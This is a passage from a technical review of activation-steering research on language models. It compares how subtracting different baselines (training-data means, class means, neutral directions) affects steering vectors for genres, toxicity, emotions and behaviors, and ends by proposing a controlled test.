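Sofroniew and colleagues found that their emotion vectors had large effects on Claude's behavior, but they subtracted the same baseline from every vector. Testing how the subtraction affects steering requires comparing vectors made with different baselines, or with none.

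### Steering with and without the mean

Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, wanted to steer a model toward whatever a set of example texts has in common, even if the property has no obvious opposite. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the model on the target texts and average the activations at one layer over all token positions.
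2. Do the same with a sample of the model's training data.
3. Subtract the training-data average from the target average.
4. Add a multiple of the result to the activation at the final token position while the model generates text.

Each activation from the target texts can be modeled as a sum, xᵢ = aᵢf + b + nᵢ, where f is the direction for the target property, b is the component shared by all activations, and nᵢ is everything specific to that activation. If the nᵢ are independent and average zero, the mean over many activations approaches af + b, where a is the average of the aᵢ. The training-data mean is roughly b, so subtracting it leaves roughly af. Anything else the target texts share, such as their style, also remains.

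Without the subtraction, the steering vector is b + af, and most of it may be b. If b is perpendicular to af and ten times as long, the component along f is only about 10% of the vector's length. The activation h also contains b. Suppose h = b + d, where d is what the model represents about the current prompt. Adding the uncentered mean at λ = 1 gives 2b + d + af. If b is much longer than d and af, the next layer normalization divides this sum by about twice the usual length, which halves both d and af. A larger λ weakens d further, while af never exceeds the strength it would have with the centered vector at λ = 1.

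Jorgensen and colleagues ranked words for each vector by comparing it with the output vectors of GPT-2 XL. At layer 29, the uncentered vectors for fantasy, science fiction and sports stories had the same top five words, including "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". After centering, the top words included "enchanted" for fantasy, "interstellar" for science fiction and "victorious" for sports. Some overlap remained at layer 40, where "millennia" ranked high for both fantasy and science fiction. This is unsurprising because the baseline was ordinary web text, and subtracting it does not remove what stories have in common.

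In the toxicity experiment, GPT-2 Small continued the first halves of 95 toxic comments. The target texts were 500 affectionate paragraphs written by GPT-3.5. According to two automatic classifiers, the centered vector made the continuations less toxic and more positive than the uncentered one did. It also did better than ActAdd, an existing method that subtracts the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love". A centered vector made from non-toxic comments reduced toxicity without making the text much more positive.

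The paper lists a single tuned strength for the affectionate text, so the uncentered vector may not have been tested at its own best strength. The researchers also did not measure fluency. Many of the sample continuations are barely coherent and repeat the word "love", and such text could still score well on both classifiers.

In the genre experiment, GPT-2 Small continued stories from one genre while the researchers steered it toward another. They counted words that appeared in only one genre's example stories. In all three pairings, steering produced more words from the target genre and fewer from the original one. However, they tested the centered vector only against no steering, so the experiment does not show that the subtraction was necessary.

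The most informative experiment used function vectors, which are meant to make a model perform a task without examples. The researchers averaged the activations of GPT-J-6B on prompts containing examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital. Adding this average while the model reads "England:" should make it answer "London". Across six tasks, accuracy at layer 15 was 29.2% with the uncentered average and 45.7% with the centered one. Most of the gain came from two tasks, naming capitals and translating English into French.

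Here the uncentered and centered vectors came from the same data and layer. But subtraction also shortens the vector, and the paper doesn't mention matching the lengths. Centering also did not help at every layer. Jorgensen and colleagues expected it to help most where anisotropy was greatest, but differences in average cosine between layers did not seem to predict the gain. This may be because centering can help only at layers where adding the task direction triggers the task.

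### When the baseline cancels

Many steering vectors are the difference between two means, μ₊ for texts with a property and μ₋ for texts with its opposite. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) points out that centering has no effect on such a vector, because any constant offset m cancels:

(μ₊ − m) − (μ₋ − m) = μ₊ − μ₋

*Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) obtains the same result after subtracting the overall mean from each vector. Steering from one value of a variable to another uses the difference between two of these vectors, so the overall mean cancels. This supports a suggestion by Jorgensen and colleagues that methods based on opposites implicitly center the activations.

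The researcher still has to choose what to subtract. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) distinguishes μ₊ − μ₋ from μ₊ − μ₀, where μ₀ is the mean activation for texts without the attribute. For sentiment, μ₊ − μ₋ compares positive texts with negative ones, while μ₊ − μ₀ compares them with texts that express no sentiment. Steering with either vector might make a model's output more positive, but if positive and negative texts are equally emotional, only μ₊ − μ₀ also contains general emotionality.

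Xenos and colleagues compared two baselines on AxBench, a set of tests for steering a model toward concepts such as fishing or dog training. They subtracted either G, the mean of the class means, or the mean activation on texts without any of the concepts. They used the same layer for both, scaled both vectors to the same length and tried the same range of strengths. Subtracting G gave better results in all three models. Judging by their reported totals, the gain was roughly 0.2 to 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 2.

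They also tested a filter that removes directions in which the other classes vary more than the target class. It improved the results with both baselines and reduced the gap between the baselines to at most about 0.2 points, so the filter and the better baseline seem to correct some of the same errors. TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, has only two classes of examples, so both baselines should give the same direction. The higher scores there, such as 92.2 instead of 84.8 for Gemma-2-9B, should therefore come from the filter.

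The same paper shows that a contaminated vector steers worse. With the topic-skewed dataset described earlier, the score for vectors with G subtracted fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Removing the topic direction from those vectors raised the score to 0.583, which is good evidence that the topic caused the drop.

### Six emotional versions of one scenario

*Do LLMs "Feel"?* uses a more closely matched baseline, the mean over six emotional versions of the same scenario. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini write 480 short everyday scenarios without emotion words, then instructed Llama-3.2-3B to respond to each with anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise or disgust. They recorded the activations at the last token of the input. To test the resulting vectors, they removed the emotion instruction and added a vector in each of ten layers while the model read new scenarios. Each added vector was about 14%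 as long as the activation.

The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether the responses had the intended emotion, and checked its judgments. Steering succeeded in 91.22% of cases with Llama. They then repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows success rates on the new events. The last column gives results for adding emotion signals only to selected neurons and attention heads (parallel units within the attention step), at double strength.

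| Emotion | Llama, steering | Qwen, steering | Qwen, instruction | Qwen, selected parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 93% | 1% | 96% | 18% |
| Sadness | 96% | 5% | 87% | 57% |
| Happiness | 100% | 93% | 91% | 87% |
| Fear | 97% | 0% | 94% | 41% |
| Surprise | 68% | 93% | 94% | 95% |
| Disgust | 94% | 4% | 88% | 100% |

The researchers attribute Qwen's failures to safety training that prevents it from expressing negative emotions. But Qwen expressed these emotions readily when instructed to. The signals in the last column also have the mean over the six versions subtracted, and they produced disgust every time. The failure with disgust is therefore more likely due to the choice of layers or the steering strength than to the baseline. The paper's plots of Qwen's activations also show emotion clusters, so visible clusters did not predict whether steering would work.

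The paper argues that the success in Llama shows the mean of the six versions is neutral. By the same reasoning, the failures in Qwen would count against that claim. The tables also don't give a success rate for responses without steering or an instruction, and some responses to happy events would probably sound happy anyway.

The six versions differ only in the instruction, so subtracting the mean removes the event but not the instruction. The vectors may therefore represent an instruction to sound angry rather than anger itself, and adding one may have much the same effect as giving that instruction. Either interpretation would explain the success in Llama equally well.

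### Removing the main direction of neutral text

Khan and colleagues tested how removing the main directions of neutral text affects steering in two small Qwen2.5 models. They computed a valence direction from their eight emotion vectors by subtracting the average of the four negative ones from the average of the four positive ones. Subtracting the same baseline from all eight vectors would not change this difference, so the comparison tests the effect of removing neutral directions but not of mean-centering.

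They asked the models whether movie reviews (SST-2) and tweets (TweetEval) were positive or negative. They then added or subtracted each direction at every token of the text and measured the change in the log-probability of "positive" relative to "negative". The table shows the results for vectors 5% as long as the activation. The sentiment direction in the last column comes from texts labeled positive or negative.

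| Model and test | Valence, unchanged | Valence, neutral direction removed | Strongest of 50 random directions | Sentiment direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, movie reviews | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 1.19 |
| 3B, movie reviews | 0.34 | 1.21 | 0.47 | 2.33 |
| 0.5B, tweets | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| 3B, tweets | 0.28 | 1.21 | 0.59 | 1.31 |

The unchanged valence direction had less effect than the strongest random direction. Removing the main component of variation among neutral texts from it made its effect 3.5 to 8 times as large. The procedure removed only this component because it alone explained more than 99% of the variance among those texts. The unchanged direction probably pointed largely along this component, so little of its fixed length represented sentiment.

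This component may come from text length. In some models, the first token of a text has an extremely large activation, and averaging over n tokens leaves 1/n of it in the average. The averages for short and long texts then differ mostly in that one direction. Subtracting a mean would not correct this, because the component's size varies from text to text.

The removal also made the vectors better at recognizing emotions in new texts. The chance that a text with a given emotion scored higher on that emotion's vector than a text without it rose from about 0.61 to 0.89. But the removal did not help classifiers trained to predict sentiment from the eight emotion scores, probably because they can learn to discount the unwanted component.

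Khan and colleagues also removed the space spanned by the eight emotion vectors from the activations. On tweets, this lowered accuracy by 9.3 points in the smaller model and 9.7 in the larger one. Removing a random space with the same number of dimensions lowered accuracy by less than one point, but it also changed the activations much less. When the researchers matched the size of the change, removing the emotion space lowered accuracy by only 2.4 and 1.1 points more than removing a random one. These gaps were almost the same, at 2.2 and 1.2 points, when the researchers first removed the neutral direction from the vectors. On movie reviews, none of the gaps remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

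The emotion spaces contain 41 to 67% of the squared length of the sentiment direction, compared with about 1% or less for random spaces, so the results may reflect positive and negative sentiment more than the separate emotions.

### Why mean differences steer unreliably

Even without a baseline problem, steering often fails for individual inputs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) studied steering in Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an AI assistant's behavior and personality. The steering vector was the mean, over 250 questions, of the activation for the answer with the target behavior minus the activation for the answer without it.

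The vectors worked on average, but for about a third of the test questions they made the intended answer less likely. The share ranged from 3% to 50% across the 36 sets. Braun found two properties of the training activations that predicted success:

- **Agreement.** Steering worked better when the individual differences pointed in similar directions.
- **Separation.** It also worked better when the activations for the two answers overlapped less along the steering vector.

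Agreement among the differences also affects the steering vector's length, because differences that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged. Individual differences were about twice as long as their mean in the most steerable sets, and more than four times as long in the least steerable. If all the differences within a set have the same length, their average cosine with the steering vector is about 0.5 in the most steerable sets and below 0.25 in the least. With cosines this low, one fixed vector poorly approximates the change that the behavior requires on each question.

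High agreement can also come from the wording of the prompts, because repeating the same pair of instructions adds the same component to every difference, whether or not that component helps with steering. Braun tried seven kinds of training prompt, some with an instruction to show or avoid the behavior. The versions that ended before the answer gave very consistent differences. In most sets, the mean of only ten differences had a cosine above 0.95 with the mean of 500. But none of the seven kinds steered consistently better than the others.

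### What a successful push shows

Braun's seven kinds of prompt produced vectors for the same behavior that steered about equally well on average, even though some pairs had cosines as low as 0.07. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found, in two models and five traits, that different extraction methods, and even the addition of perpendicular components, gave vectors with equivalent effects on behavior. The paper concludes that a vector's effect on behavior is not enough to show that it represents a particular concept.

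Steering vectors that point in different directions can have the same effect if later layers are insensitive to some directions. Suppose v steers the model, and n is a perpendicular vector of the same length that has no effect on later layers. Then v + n steers the model in the same way as v, but the cosine between them is only 0.71. Adding different components like n to several steering vectors could therefore change the cosines between them without changing their effects.

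Successful steering also cannot show that a group of inputs is a category that the model uses. Suppose a researcher averages the output vectors for "dog", "sandwich" and "running", subtracts the mean output vector of the vocabulary, and adds the result to a model's final activation. If the three centered output vectors are roughly perpendicular and equally long, all three words become more likely, even though the group is arbitrary. Vectors from random groups of the same size are therefore a useful control for steering as well as for cosines.

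A failed steering attempt is no more conclusive about the groups than a successful one. The researcher may have used the wrong layer, token position or strength, as the results for disgust in Qwen suggest. Testing several strengths and layers on separate prompts makes a failure more informative.

### A comparison that isolates the baseline

The fairest way to test a baseline is to change only the subtraction and keep the data, layer, token position and vector length the same. The table shows how close three of the studies come to this.

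| Study | What changed | Matched vector length? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jorgensen and colleagues, function vectors | Training-data mean subtracted or not | Not mentioned | Accuracy of 45.7% with subtraction, 29.2% without |
| Xenos and colleagues, AxBench | Mean of class means or mean of texts without the concepts | Yes | Class means better by about 0.2 to 0.3 points out of 2 |
| Khan and colleagues, valence | Main neutral direction removed or not | Yes | Effect 3.5 to 8 times as large with removal |

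Xenos and colleagues come closest to isolating the choice of mean, but the data differ slightly because G also uses texts about other concepts. Comparisons between studies are less useful because the source of the activations usually differs too. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) varies this source by taking activations from the prompt, the answer or both. It groups the method of Jorgensen and colleagues with those that average over all the tokens of an answer.

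A direct test would compare three vectors made from the same target mean, one with nothing subtracted, one with the mean of ordinary text subtracted, and one with the mean of the class means subtracted. The researcher would scale the vectors to the same length, add each one at the same layer and position, and score both the intended property and fluency. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) fixes the direction, layer, position and strength before the test and includes random vectors of the same length, and both safeguards would help here.

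When the vectors have equal lengths, the uncentered one is at a disadvantage because the shared component b takes up part of its length. The researcher could therefore repeat the test using the best strength for each vector, chosen on separate prompts. If the centered vector still did better, b would be making steering worse in some way beyond taking up length. Adding b alone would show that effect directly.

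The researcher could test the clusters themselves by adding each topic's vector in turn, measuring how much it changes the model's output about every other topic, and checking which baseline's table of cosines best predicts these effects on new prompts.
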